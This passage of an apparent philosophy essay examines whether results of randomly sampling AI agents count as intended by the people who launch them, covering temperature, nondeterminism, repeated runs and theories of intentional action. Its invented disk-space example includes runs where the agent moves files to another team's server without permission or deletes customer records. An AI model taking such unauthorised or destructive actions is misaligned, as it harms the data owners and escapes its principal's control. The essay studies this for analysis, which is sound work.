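# When the outcomes of stochastic AI agents count as intended by the people they act for

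## How sampling puts chance into an agent's work, and what it means to intend a result

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file system, an email account or a database, that carries out a task in many steps with little human input. The person or organisation that instructs it is the principal. Agents now write software, answer customers and maintain servers. Unlike most ordinary software, an agent can produce different results when given the same instruction twice, because it picks each piece of its output partly at random.

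Chance in an agent's work makes an old problem in the philosophy of action harder. Someone using a hammer can usually tell what they meant to happen from what merely happened. A principal who acts through an agent starts a process with a range of possible results, some wanted, some tolerable and a few terrible. It is less clear which of those results the principal intended, which they brought about on purpose, and which they must answer for. The answer depends partly on philosophy and law, and partly on where the chance comes from, how large it is, and whether the principal can do anything about it.

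### From scores to a draw

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. From the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function with the name softmax turns them into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in agents, give the formula. If token i has the score z_i, and T is a setting with the name "temperature", then the probability of token i is

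p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

where K is the size of the vocabulary.

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At temperature 0.5 every score doubles before the exponential, and the probabilities become about 87, 12 and 2 percent (rounding takes the total to 101). Lower temperatures favour the highest-scoring token, and higher ones give the others more of a chance.

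The program then draws a token at random, a step called sampling. It lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and outputs the token whose segment contains the number. At temperature 1, the first token in the example covers the line up to about 0.67 and the second runs from there to 0.91, so a draw of 0.70 produces the second token. At temperature 0.5, the same draw produces the first. The program adds the new token to the text, the model computes new scores, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times in one piece of work.

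With some of the strongest current models, a principal who wants to reduce the role of chance cannot do so by lowering the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* (2026) tells callers to leave the temperature setting out of their requests. For the preceding version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page (2026) states that temperature "must be 1.0 or unset". A principal can still decide whether to use the agent, how to word the instruction, and how often to run it.

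### How one draw changes a run

In a chat, a different token usually changes only the phrasing, but an agent's text becomes action, so a different token can change what the agent does. Hydari and Iqbal compare a database query for accounts whose status is "active" with one for accounts that are "active" or "pending". The queries differ by a few tokens but select different sets of accounts. The result then goes back into the model's input, and every score the model computes afterwards depends on it.

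Small chances of a slip accumulate over a run, meaning one complete attempt at a task, from instruction to result. An agent that keeps to a sensible plan with 99 percent probability at each step has an 82 percent chance of getting through 20 steps without a slip, but only a 37 percent chance of getting through 100. A rare result can also come from a series of tokens that are not themselves rare. Three successive draws of the 9 percent token from the example above have a probability of about 7 in 10,000. So discarding the least likely tokens before each draw, as many systems do, does not reliably rule out the least likely results.

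That arithmetic treats the steps as independent, but they are not. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed records of 22 models each attempting 108 office and programming tasks three times. In 22.5 percent of model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. This figure understates the unreliability because the total includes the 65 percent of pairs in which the model failed every time. Among the pairs with at least one success, nearly two thirds (515 of 801) also had at least one failure.

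Lee also identified the tools that most successful runs of each task used. When an agent called a tool outside that set, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Lee interprets this as self-reinforcing drift, but some of the pattern may arise because agents try unusual tools when a run is already in trouble. The models were also weaker than today's, and the best completed 38.6 percent of the tasks.

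The wording of an instruction also affects how much an agent's runs vary. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks at temperature 1, with simulated tools that always returned the same answer to the same call. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 across repeated runs, while the details passed to those tools scored 0.69. For deliberately vague requests the score for details fell to 0.52, against 0.72 for clear ones, and vagueness had a larger effect than the choice of model. These are older models as well, but a principal who gives vague instructions probably still widens the spread of results.

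Yagubyan found that variation in the details did not predict failure, and concludes that such variation is benign. It surely is when the detail is the capitalisation of a name in a contact search, but the finding is less reassuring when the detail is the name of the folder to delete.

Runs can differ almost from the start and go wrong much later, so often no single step can be identified as the mistake. The two studies' findings are compatible with this because they counted different things. Yagubyan counted any difference between runs, which mostly took two or three tool calls, and found that 60 percent of first differences occurred in the first two steps. Lee counted only differences that separate success from failure, in tasks of about twenty calls, and found no measurable gap between successful and failed runs until well past the halfway point.

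### Temperature zero, seeds and what counts as chance

A program can also skip the draw and always output the highest-scoring token, which people loosely call "temperature zero". In principle, this makes the output a fixed function of the input, but Anthropic's *Glossary* for developers warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs at that setting.

An experiment in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City",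 and they continued to diverge after that.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 returns 0, but if it subtracts first, it returns 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores higher, so other users' requests arriving at the same time can change the answer. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten system took 42 seconds to do work that had previously taken 26.

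LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the same remedy into SGLang, a widely available program for running models. The problem persists elsewhere, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) treats differences between the outputs of batched and unbatched requests at temperature zero as a current problem in evaluations.

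None of this is chance in the physicist's sense. The hardware and the traffic determine the rounding errors. Sampling above temperature zero normally uses a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that computes all its numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed, model, input and hardware therefore produce the same text each time. Hydari and Iqbal supply scripts that show this with two copies of GPT-2, a small early model. One might object, then, that an agent's run has a fixed result from the moment it starts, and that it is a mistake to speak of probabilities.

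The objection would also rule out chance in card games. The order of a shuffled pack is fixed before anyone turns over a card, yet a player who bets on the ace of spades still has one chance in 52, because probability here measures what someone in a given position can predict. A principal who doesn't know the seed, can't compute its consequences and can't see the other traffic on the server is in the same position as the card player. Commercial services seldom let principals predict outputs with certainty. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide, for instance, describes a seed setting that makes outputs only "(mostly) deterministic".

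How far a result is a matter of luck depends on what the principal knows as well as on how the agent samples. A principal who runs the model on their own machine, with a frozen copy of the files, could try seeds until one led to the result they wanted, then launch the agent for real with that seed under the same conditions. The numbers would still be pseudo-random, but the principal would no longer be taking a chance.

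### An agent told to free disk space

An invented example will make the rest easier to follow. A manager tells an agent to free disk space on a company server without touching customer data. To see how the agent behaves, imagine 1,000 runs of that instruction, each starting from an identical copy of the server:

| Result | Runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes old logs and frees the space | 930 |
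| The agent fails and does no harm | 60 |
| The agent frees the space by moving files to another team's server without permission | 9 |
| The agent deletes customer records | 1 |

The table shows the instruction's outcome distribution, which is the set of its possible results with the probability of each. For this example, the frequencies are the true probabilities.

Suppose a second principal has access to the same server and a grudge against the company. He launches the same agent with the same words, hoping that it will delete the customer records. Each outcome is exactly as likely as it was for the manager. If the agent deletes the records in both cases, the same things happen on the machine, and the cases differ only in what the two people wanted and perhaps in what they knew.

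### Four questions about one result

"Did the principal intend it?" runs together at least four questions, and they come apart in the example.

A result is intended, in the sense used here, if the principal aims at it either as an end or as a means to an end. One test is whether the principal would count the attempt as a failure if the result did not come about. The manager would be delighted if no customer record ever disappeared, so she does not aim at the deletion. The ill-wisher would count 999 of the 1,000 runs as failures, so he does aim at the result he wants. He also acts to bring it about, whereas a rival who merely learned of the launch might only hope for it.

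What a principal foresees is separate from what they intend. The ill-wisher knows the agent might delete customer records but doesn't expect it to. He expects it to remove some old logs, which would help a company he hates, and he doesn't aim at that. Whether the manager foresaw the loss of customer records depends on what she was thinking. Everyone who uses an agent knows that something could go wrong, but that knowledge is too vague to count as foreseeing this particular loss. However, she told the agent to leave customer data alone, which suggests that the risk had occurred to her.

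She would learn little from testing about how likely a deletion is. If she tried the agent ten times first, the chance of seeing no deletion would be 99 percent; after 300 trials it would still be 74 percent. Even a tester who saw exactly one deletion in 1,000 trials could conclude only that the true rate was probably between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends repeated trials with stated margins of error for this sort of reason.

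A separate question is what each principal did intentionally. Both launched the agent on purpose. If the ill-wisher gets the one run in a thousand that deletes the records, it is disputed whether he deleted them on purpose, since on some views an outcome that depends on so much luck is not intentional. The nine runs that move files raise a different difficulty, because in those the manager gets the free space she wanted by a route she never planned.

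Finally, a principal may have to answer for results well beyond what anyone aimed at, whether by explaining, taking blame or paying. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, concedes that hardly anyone intends an AI system's harmful output. He argues that responsibility should instead follow the deliberate human choices behind the system, from its training objective to its deployment and use, and should grow with how specific each intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. He also distinguishes a goal, which is what the system's objective encodes, from an intention, which is a person's act of choosing that goal and endorsing it. On this usage, the disk-space agent can have a goal, but any intention belongs to the people around it.

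A clear attraction of Hilbert's account is that someone can be answerable for a harm nobody wanted. But the account stretches the word "intent". If every deliberate choice that contributed to a result counts as intent behind it, then the manager and the ill-wisher look alike, since both deliberately launched the same agent. They differ in their aims, and anyone giving an account of answerability has to decide how much that difference should count.

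### Many runs

Principals seldom run an agent only once. Let p be the probability of some result in a single run. The result fails to occur in that run with probability 1-p, and it fails to occur in all of n independent runs with probability (1-p)^n. So the probability that it occurs at least once is

1-(1-p)^n

The chance p that the agent deletes customer records in a single run is 0.001, or 0.1 percent. Someone who launches it hoping for that result has a 9.5 percent chance of getting it at least once in 100 runs, just over 50 percent in 693, and 95 percent in 3,000. The same chances apply to a manager who doesn't want the records deleted. If she runs the agent every night for a year, the chance of at least one deletion is 31 percent, and if she does so on ten servers, it is 97 percent. Running the agent more often doesn't make the deletion any more her aim, but it makes it much harder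 for her to say that she had no reason to expect it.

In large services, the same effect appears at once instead of over a year. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of its users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. He uses a figure of 900 million weekly users, which gives 630,000 people.

The formula is accurate only with the right p, as results from *τ*-bench, a test of customer-service agents, show. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 61 percent of the test's retail tasks on a single attempt and 25 percent on all eight of eight attempts. If every task had carried the same 61 percent chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2 percent. The average probably mixed easy tasks, which the model nearly always completed, with hard ones that it nearly always failed. A principal who wants to know the risk of repeating one task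 needs the success rate for that task, because a published average over many tasks can overstate or understate it.

It also requires that runs don't affect one another. The 1,000 imagined runs each started from an identical copy of the server, but a manager who repeats the instruction every night on the same server starts each run from whatever state the last one left. The first successful run deletes the old logs, so the next one finds fewer to delete, and eventually the agent must look for space elsewhere. The probability of a bad result may then rise from night to night, and tests on a fresh server would understate it.

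## The view that luck rules out intentional action

If the ill-wisher's agent deletes the customer records, he gets a result that he wanted and acted to bring about. Many philosophers would still deny that he deleted the records intentionally. Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, put a professional golfer's chance of a hole-in-one at about 1 in 3,000, and hesitate to say that even the greatest golfer of all time makes one intentionally. The ill-wisher's odds are about three times better, but he needs no skill comparable to the golfer's.

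The case for this view starts from the claim that doing something intentionally takes more than wanting a result and getting it. If that were enough, everyone who bought a lottery ticket hoping to win, and won, would have won on purpose. Similarly, a novice throwing a first dart and an expert may both want to hit the bullseye and succeed. If only the expert hit it intentionally, the difference must lie in something other than the wish and the result. As Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) note in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, philosophers of action commonly accept that someone can intend a thing and succeed without doing it intentionally, but they disagree about what else is required.

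### Mele and Moser's four conditions

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser gave a detailed answer in "Intentional Action" (1994). Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, quotes their analysis in full and considers it the most convincing one so far, though he goes on to revise it. Slightly simplified, it states that a person does something intentionally if and only if:

1. doing it is an action of theirs;
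2. in doing it they follow a plan, which belongs to an intention of theirs and guides what they do;
3. either the process that brings about the result is close to the one their evidence made most likely, or their success shows a suitably reliable skill;
4. the route they take is a suitably reliable way of succeeding, and its reliability depends on their having control over whether they succeed when they try.

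The requirement about evidence comes from cases like the following. Ann hands out admission slips at a concert hall, giving men blue slips from her left pocket and women red slips from her right. One of the slips in her left pocket is white litmus paper that turns blue when a human hand touches it. She gives it to Harry without looking, it turns blue, and Harry has the right slip. Ann did what she meant to do, but by a very different process from the one she had reason to expect. A manager who believed that her disk-space agent ran a fixed script, when it was actually sampling its way through the files, would be in a similar position.

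Mele and Moser test reliability by imagining an observer who knows how skilled the person is and has the person's evidence, minus anything misleading. The person passes only if this observer could reasonably predict that the attempt will succeed. The ill-wisher fails, because anyone who knew the odds would predict that the customer records would survive.

### Ninety-seven percent and no control

A high chance of success doesn't settle whether someone brought about an outcome intentionally either. Mele and Moser describe a man named Mike, who is about to throw two fair dice and will win $20 unless both land on six. He plans to throw any other combination, knows there is a slight risk of failing, and throws a seven. He would have won with 35 of the 36 equally likely combinations, so his chance was about 97 percent (Shepherd's book gives 92).

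Mike meets nearly every condition in Mele and Moser's analysis. Throwing the dice is an action, he has a plan, and the dice behave as his evidence would lead him to expect. The observer would confidently predict his win. Mele and Moser nonetheless deny that he intentionally threw a winning combination, because "Mike has no control over which sides land face up". They regard his success as "statistically reliable luck", which is excluded only by the last part of their analysis, the requirement that reliability come from control. Shepherd would count the winning throw as intentional because he thinks reliability is the most anyone can require.

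One explanation of why it matters where the 97 percent comes from uses the philosopher John Bishop's account of control, which Carter and Shepherd quote in *Intentional action and knowledge-centred theories of control*. For Bishop, a person has control only if, over a wide range of cases, they would have behaved differently to match a different intention. If we extend the test from behaviour to results, Mike fails it. Had he wanted two sixes, he would have thrown the same dice in the same way and almost certainly not got them. An expert darts player who wants the treble twenty instead of the bullseye throws differently, and the dart usually lands somewhere else.

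A good baseball batter is in the reverse of Mike's position, with plenty of control but poor odds. In 2003 Albert Pujols, one of the best batters of his time, got a hit in about 36 percent of his attempts, against a league average of about 26 percent. Shepherd and Carter judge that he got many of those hits intentionally, since his practice and physical ability explain why he had more of them than other players. That supports the idea that control matters more than odds, but it is awkward for Mele and Moser, because an observer who knew Pujols's average would predict failure on any given attempt. By their test, even he might never get a hit intentionally. They could reply, and probably should, that being "suitably" reliable requires less reliability for hard tasks than for easy ones, as long as the reliability still comes from the person.

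### Knowing how to bring a result about

Pavese and colleagues argue that the missing element is knowledge. Their Knowledge-How Hypothesis is that knowing how to do something is part of what explains doing it intentionally. They trace the idea to Gilbert Ryle, who contrasted a clown with a klutz. Both tumble, but only the clown does so on purpose, and part of the reason seems to be that only the clown knows how to tumble. According to a companion claim, the Knowledge Hypothesis, the knowledge required is knowing, of some means, that it is a means to the result.

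In an example from Katherine Hawley, Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes that her smoking does it. In fact, he is annoyed by the way she taps on her cigarette box, which she does whenever she smokes. She succeeds every time, yet it seems wrong to say that she annoys him intentionally. Pavese and colleagues explain this by saying that she doesn't know what means she is using.

They apply the same idea to a lottery. Alvin's employer makes every employee pick a number between 1 and 1,000,000, and the winner gets a cruise. Alvin hates cruises and wants to lose. His chance of losing is 999,999 in a million. He picks 98,021, the draw produces 95,500, and he loses. His belief that he would lose was true and well supported, but it rested only on the odds, and epistemologists generally deny that such a belief is knowledge. On this account, Alvin didn't know that picking 98,021 was a way to lose,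 so he didn't lose intentionally.

Now suppose a reliable source had told Alvin that the chief executive had rigged the draw to produce 95,500. He again picks 98,021 and loses. This time he knows a way to lose, which is to pick any number other than 95,500, and he uses it. It is natural to say that he lost on purpose, and the people Pavese and colleagues questioned were much more willing to say so than in the fair draw. An account based on control gives the same verdicts, because no choice of number would have changed Alvin's chances in the fair draw, while he could win or lose at will in the rigged one.

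The two accounts may be closer than they look. In a well-known example from Donald Davidson, a man presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten legible carbon copies, without any confidence that he is succeeding. Davidson thought that if the copies come out, the man made them intentionally. Pavese and colleagues suggest that the hypothesis can allow this, because he knows how to do things that are a possible means to ten copies, such as pressing hard. But picking a number at random is also a possible means of losing a lottery, and a far more reliable one, so the hypothesis has to explain why a possible means is enough for the copier but not for Alvin. The obvious difference is that pressing harder improves the copier's chances, whereas switching numbers doesn't change Alvin's. The know-how account therefore seems to need the notion of control to distinguish the two cases.

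Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese have tried instead to explain control in terms of knowledge. In their theory, a person controls what they are doing if and only if they know, through exercising their know-how, that they are doing it. Carter and Shepherd object that this risks being circular, because exercising know-how means carrying out an intention in the right way, and the most natural account of "the right way" already includes control.

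They also borrow a counterexample from Ernest Sosa. Instructors strap sleeping trainee pilots into cockpits, some in real planes and some in perfect simulators, and then wake them. Simone wakes in a real plane and shoots real targets with great accuracy. She doesn't know she is hitting real targets, because she could easily have been in a simulator, but she surely controls her shots. The example is persuasive, and it matters for agents because a principal who is asleep while an agent works doesn't know what the agent is doing either.

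### Neither intentional nor unintentional

Denying that the ill-wisher deleted the records intentionally may seem to imply that he deleted them unintentionally, which is hardly right, since he hoped they would be deleted. A puzzle that Ronald Butler posed in 1977, quoted in *The Butler problem revisited* (Nadelhoffer 2004), led to a solution. Brown throws a die hoping for a six and gets one, and we don't say that he threw it intentionally. Brown then puts one cartridge in a six-chambered revolver, spins the chamber, aims at Smith and pulls the trigger, hoping to kill him. If Smith dies, we do say that Brown killed him intentionally, although the chance was one in six both times.

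E. J. Lowe replied in 1978 that we are right to deny that Brown threw the six intentionally, but wrong to say that he killed Smith intentionally with the revolver. Lowe held that Brown did both "not-intentionally", which is different from doing them by mistake. He thought we judge the killing differently only because killing is wrong and throwing a six isn't. He later changed the example so that the die is a bomb that explodes, and kills Smith, only if it lands on six. A single throw then produces both results, so Brown seems to have no more control over the death than over the six. According to Davies (1982), in *Intentionality*, Lowe considers the killing "neither intentional nor unintentional".

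Mele and Moser also recognise a middle category, but they introduce it for side effects. A sniper shoots a soldier, knowing that the noise will alert the enemy. He doesn't alert them by accident, so it isn't unintentional, but he isn't trying to alert them, so it isn't intentional either. Brown's case is different because Brown aims at the result but lacks control over it. Calling both cases "nonintentional" is harmless as long as nobody concludes that Brown and the sniper are equally innocent.

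Kim Davies had earlier offered a compromise between Lowe and common opinion. In *Killing People Intentionally, By Chance*, Davies asks whether Brown would have used any suitable method to kill Smith. If he would have, and the revolver was just one opportunity, he killed Smith intentionally, though it was not intentional that he did so on this particular occasion. If he wanted to kill Smith only in this one game of chance, he intended no more than "to have a shot at it".

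### The ill-wisher and the manager

The ill-wisher doesn't meet the conditions for intentional action on any version of the view. He types the same words as the manager, and he could have typed them even if he had wanted the records to survive. He also doesn't know how to get the agent to delete the records. Will Small, whose position Shepherd and Carter discuss, would add that someone with so little control merely aspires to a result and doesn't intend it. This report uses "intend" less strictly, so that aiming at a result is enough.

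If the ill-wisher instead launches the agent with a seed that he already knows will lead to the deletion, he is like Alvin with inside information about the draw, and he deletes the records intentionally. Davies also accepts that someone who sets up dice games until he throws a six can throw one intentionally, though not on any particular throw. By the same reasoning, an ill-wisher who kept relaunching the agent until the records were gone would delete them intentionally, even though chance determined which run did it.

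None of this excuses someone who launches an agent once and gets lucky. Davies would still hold Brown responsible for Smith's death, and Mele points out that we blame drunk drivers for deaths they didn't cause intentionally. Mele thought that people call lucky wrongdoing intentional because they forget that we can blame someone for unintentional harm. But nearly half the students Nadelhoffer tested still called it intentional after considering a drunk-driving case.

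The verdict on the manager is harder to accept. Suppose she knows only roughly how the agent works, types one sentence and goes home. The observer would predict success because 93 percent of runs go as she planned, but that reliability comes mainly from the people who built the agent. If her 93 percent is therefore like Mike's 97 percent, she doesn't free the space intentionally, even when the agent does exactly what she asked.

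### How far a principal can have control

That conclusion would cover many ordinary requests. People ask agents for programs, translations and travel bookings, and mostly get what they asked for. If they merely got lucky, so did anyone who got what they wanted by giving a good builder a clear brief. Mele doesn't seem to accept that conclusion. In an example that Shepherd cites, Mele sends his daughter an email to make her laugh, and judges that he makes her laugh intentionally, although he isn't aware of it when she does. Once he has sent the email, whether she laughs is up to her, but a father usually knows what his daughter finds funny and can write accordingly.

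People who think luck rules out intentional action can say the same of principals. Nothing Mike knows about dice would help him, but a manager who understands agents can name the folder that holds the logs, exclude the backups and try the instruction on a copy of the server first. Yagubyan found that clear requests produce more consistent details than vague ones, which suggests that such efforts have some effect. If, in the invented example, they raised the number of successful runs from 930 in 1,000 to 985, the extra 55 would clearly be her doing.

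She also deserves a good deal of credit for the other 930. If she had wanted the agent to compress the logs instead of deleting them, she would have typed that, and the agent would usually have done it. Her results therefore depend on her intentions, unlike Mike's. Mele and Moser require no special skill of someone with accurate evidence about the process, so a plain sentence may be enough if she understands roughly what the agent will do with it. This answer removes much of the difficulty for ordinary requests. It doesn't change the verdict on the ill-wisher, because his wish has no effect on what the agent does.

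The know-how account has more trouble here. If a one-in-a-million chance of winning stops Alvin from knowing how to lose, then a 7 percent chance that the plan will fail should stop the manager from knowing how to free the space. The more generous standard used for the copier would help her, since she knows which instructions improve her chances. Without that standard, hardly anyone who works through an agent would bring about the outcome intentionally.

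Even on the control account, principals can be wrong about how much control they have. If someone ends every instruction with a favourite phrase and usually gets good results, the phrase may be helping, or it may have no more effect than a gambler's blowing on the dice. To find out, they would have to run the same task many times with the phrase and without it.

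## The view that reliable odds are enough

Such a test would show how often the phrase leads to success. For Shepherd, a success rate of that kind is the measure of how much control someone has, not just evidence of it. A person who can carry out a plan repeatedly, in slightly different circumstances, has control over the result, wherever the odds come from. On this view, the manager frees the disk space intentionally in the 930 runs that go as she planned, even though other people built the agent.

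### Control as a success rate

Shepherd describes a hopeless batter, Frankie, who wants to hit a home run, shuts his eyes, swings hard and succeeds. To find out how much control Frankie had, Shepherd would keep his intention fixed and vary the circumstances, for example by making the pitch one mile an hour faster or an inch lower, or his muscles slightly more tired. Frankie would presumably miss nearly every time, so he has very little control over hitting home runs.

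A person's degree of control over an outcome is the share of cases in which they succeed, provided that their plan helps to cause what they do in every case. Suppose Bill throws 100 darts at a bullseye. He hits it 11 times, and 82 of his darts land within five inches of it. His degree of control is therefore 0.11 for hitting the bullseye and 0.82 for landing within five inches of it.

These figures depend on which cases one counts. Shepherd asks for a set so large that adding more cases would barely change the rate, and for a clear statement of what varies within it. A professional darts player throws well almost anywhere, while an amateur may throw well only in his own pub with his own darts. Shepherd sees no need to average results from different settings into a single number. The manager's 93 percent is her rate on fresh copies of the server. Her rate may be much lower on a server that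 the agent has been cleaning for months, and both figures describe her control.

Shepherd holds that a person acts intentionally when their behaviour matches a good plan because they exercised enough control. A plan is good if following it is a reliable way of doing the kind of thing in question. He gives a separate account of when an intention causes behaviour in the normal way. A man who wants to go to Los Angeles gets there intentionally if he tells his driver the right airport and boards the right plane. If he boards the wrong plane and strong winds blow it to Los Angeles, he doesn't get there intentionally, because his behaviour no longer matches his plan.

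### Free throws and a machine that kills

Mike's win at dice, which Mele and Moser put down to luck, is the obvious problem for this view. Shepherd answers with a basketball player, Nash, who makes 92 percent of his free throws. Nash admits that some of his misses are his own fault, because he could have taken a breath or concentrated harder. But sometimes he misses after doing everything he can, because success still isn't certain. Shepherd argues that most intentional action is like this, with stretches where the odds are fixed, details hidden from the person acting, and moments when it is too late to intervene. If none of that stops Nash from scoring intentionally, Shepherd sees no clear reason why it should stop Mike from winning intentionally.

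The description closely fits an agent's run. The manager can't adjust the model's temperature, can't follow its calculations, and is at home when it deletes the logs. If Shepherd is right, these facts don't prevent the deletion from counting as intended by her, just as the ball's flight doesn't prevent Nash's shot from counting as intended by him.

One might object that Nash can improve his odds by practising. Shepherd's answer comes from Joshua Gert, who argued in 2004 against defining control as the power to change one's chance of success. A person might trigger a device that has a 92 percent chance of killing someone, with no way to change its reliability. If the victim dies, the person who triggered it has plainly killed them intentionally.

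That verdict is hard to reject, but it applies to Mike only if the two cases are alike. The device's user could have spared the victim by leaving the device alone, and Mike could have avoided throwing a winning combination by not throwing. If we count doing nothing as an alternative, both men had a great deal of influence over the result. If we count only different ways of throwing or triggering, neither had any. So anyone who treats the cases differently needs a reason other than influence. One possible reason is Lowe's suggestion that we call lucky killings intentional because killing is wrong.

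Shepherd admits that his verdict on Mike is unintuitive. It also commits him to saying that Alvin lost his employer's lottery on purpose, even in the fair draw.

### Aiming at results one doubts

A view based on success rates might seem to rule out doing difficult things intentionally. In Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), a video game player guides a missile towards a target. The game is hard and he doubts he will succeed, but he is skilled, and he hits the target in just the way he was trying to. Bratman judges that he hits it intentionally.

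Bratman then adds a second game, which the ambidextrous player plays at the same time with his other hand. Finally, Bratman links the games so that the player can't hit both targets. The player knows this but tries for both, because that improves his chance of hitting one. He hits target 1, and again he seems to do so intentionally.

Bratman uses the last case against what he calls the Simple View, that a person does something intentionally only if they intend to do it:

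1. If the player intends to hit target 1, he must also intend to hit target 2, since he tries equally hard for each.
2. It is irrational to intend two things that one knows cannot both happen.
3. The player isn't being irrational.
4. So he intends to hit neither target, and yet he hits target 1 intentionally.

Bratman uses "intend" more strictly than "aim at a result," to mean a commitment that has to fit with the person's other plans. In this sense, the player may intend only to try for each target.

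A defender of the Simple View could say that the player intends to hit *one of the two* targets and does so intentionally, but that which one he hits is an accident. Bratman accepts this description of someone who fires a single shot at two targets close together. But the player in his example watches each target separately and adjusts his aim to it, so hitting target 1 is a separate achievement.

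The same contrast applies to a principal with several agents. In a variation on the invented example, the manager tells one agent to compress the old logs and another to move them to a spare disk. The first to finish locks the folder, so only one can succeed. If each has an independent 40 percent chance of managing its task, she has a 64 percent chance of getting the space. Suppose the logs end up compressed. She gave an instruction aimed at that result, and if its wording reflects some skill of hers, Bratman's reasoning suggests that she compressed them intentionally. If she had instead told a single agent to "compress the logs or move them, whichever works", she would be more like the person firing one shot at two targets. She would have freed the space intentionally, but it would be hard to say that she compressed the logs intentionally.

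Richard Holton proposed in 2008 that people in such situations have partial intentions. For Holton, an intention is partial if it serves some end and you have at least one other intention that serves the same end. In his example, you plan to return overdue library books on the way home, but you know you may forget, so you also plan to renew them online. Partial intentions may conflict, just as someone can think rain 45 percent likely and no rain 55 percent likely.

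An intention to return *or* renew the books wouldn't explain why you should pack both, as Archer points out in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, since either one would be enough. But Archer also thinks that Holton has only described the situation a theory of partial intention ought to explain, and that ordinary intentions to *try* can explain it. Whichever of them is right, the manager has reason to give both agents the access they need, and she isn't confused in launching them together.

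The manager could become confused if the odds were better. Núñez (2020) observes in *An alternative norm of intention consistency* that pursuing two incompatible ends seems reasonable only while neither attempt is sure to succeed. If the player knew he would hit target 1 by trying, deciding to hit it would mean deciding not to hit target 2, so it would make no sense to intend both. Likewise, a manager who is certain the first agent will compress the logs can't sensibly also intend the second to move them. At 93 percent she isn't certain, so the second agent is still a reasonable backup, though it adds only a few percentage points to her chance of getting the space.

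Holton holds that intending to do something requires at most regarding success as a "live possibility", according to a review of his *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. An ill-wisher who takes his one chance in a thousand seriously might then intend the deletion, but that wouldn't settle whether he carries it out intentionally.

### Trying again, and choosing

With a single launch, the ill-wisher's control over whether the customer records disappear is 0.001, which may be lower than Frankie's control over home runs. But he can start each run from a fresh copy of the server and relaunch until the records are gone. He then has an even chance of succeeding within about 693 runs, and within 2,658 runs his chance matches the manager's chance of freeing the space in a single run. If the manager frees the space intentionally, it is hard to see why the ill-wisher wouldn't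 also be deleting the records intentionally.

Each run is still as chancy as the first, but he now controls when to stop. He checks the records after every run and launches the agent again if they are still there. If he had wanted the agent to move files to another team's server instead, he would have kept running it until it did. Unlike Mike's result, his now depends on his intention.

But suppose the records disappear on the first run. Shepherd's account seems to imply that he deleted them intentionally if he was prepared to continue for thousands more runs, because he was then following a reliable plan, but not if he meant to launch the agent only once. The events are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends entirely on what he would have done next. This is odd, but Davies's verdict on Brown and the revolver also depended on what Brown would otherwise have done.

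The plan is reliable only if nothing interrupts it. If his colleagues have a 1 percent chance of catching and stopping him on each run, he has only about a 9 percent chance of deleting the records first.

Most people who rerun an AI system do so for the milder reason that they want better options to choose from. A user who asks for ten drafts of a letter and sends the fourth chose that draft, however random the process that produced it. If each draft has a one in ten chance of having the tone they want, they have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one among the ten. But their choice covers only what they noticed. If the fourth draft contains a wrong date that they overlooked, they did not intend that mistake, even though they meant to send the letter.

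The US Copyright Office gives repetition less weight. The National Law Review quotes its January 2025 report, which describes repeated prompting as "re-rolling" the dice and "not altering the degree of control over the process". According to Jones Day's *Copyrightability of AI Outputs* (2025), the Office also says that selecting a single output from several isn't a creative act in itself. Randomness isn't the Office's main objection, since the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* quotes it as accepting that "some element of randomness does not eliminate authorship".

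The Office is right that the tenth draw has the same odds as the first. But it is asking who created the expressive parts of a work, not who brought a result about. Someone who picks a postcard from a rack chooses it intentionally, even though they didn't paint the picture on it. In the same way, a user who picks an output makes that choice intentionally but may have authored little beyond it.

Cao (2026) argues in *What Makes Creation Human?* that human authorship requires the person's reasons to shape how the work develops, so that rejecting one version can change the direction of the next. A person can regenerate an output many times and make the final selection while moving only among possibilities that the system offers. Rerunning an unchanged prompt doesn't meet Cao's requirement, but telling the agent what was wrong with the last draft may. If it does, the user has begun to change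 the odds as well as pick from the results.

### Measuring how close someone came to aiming at a result

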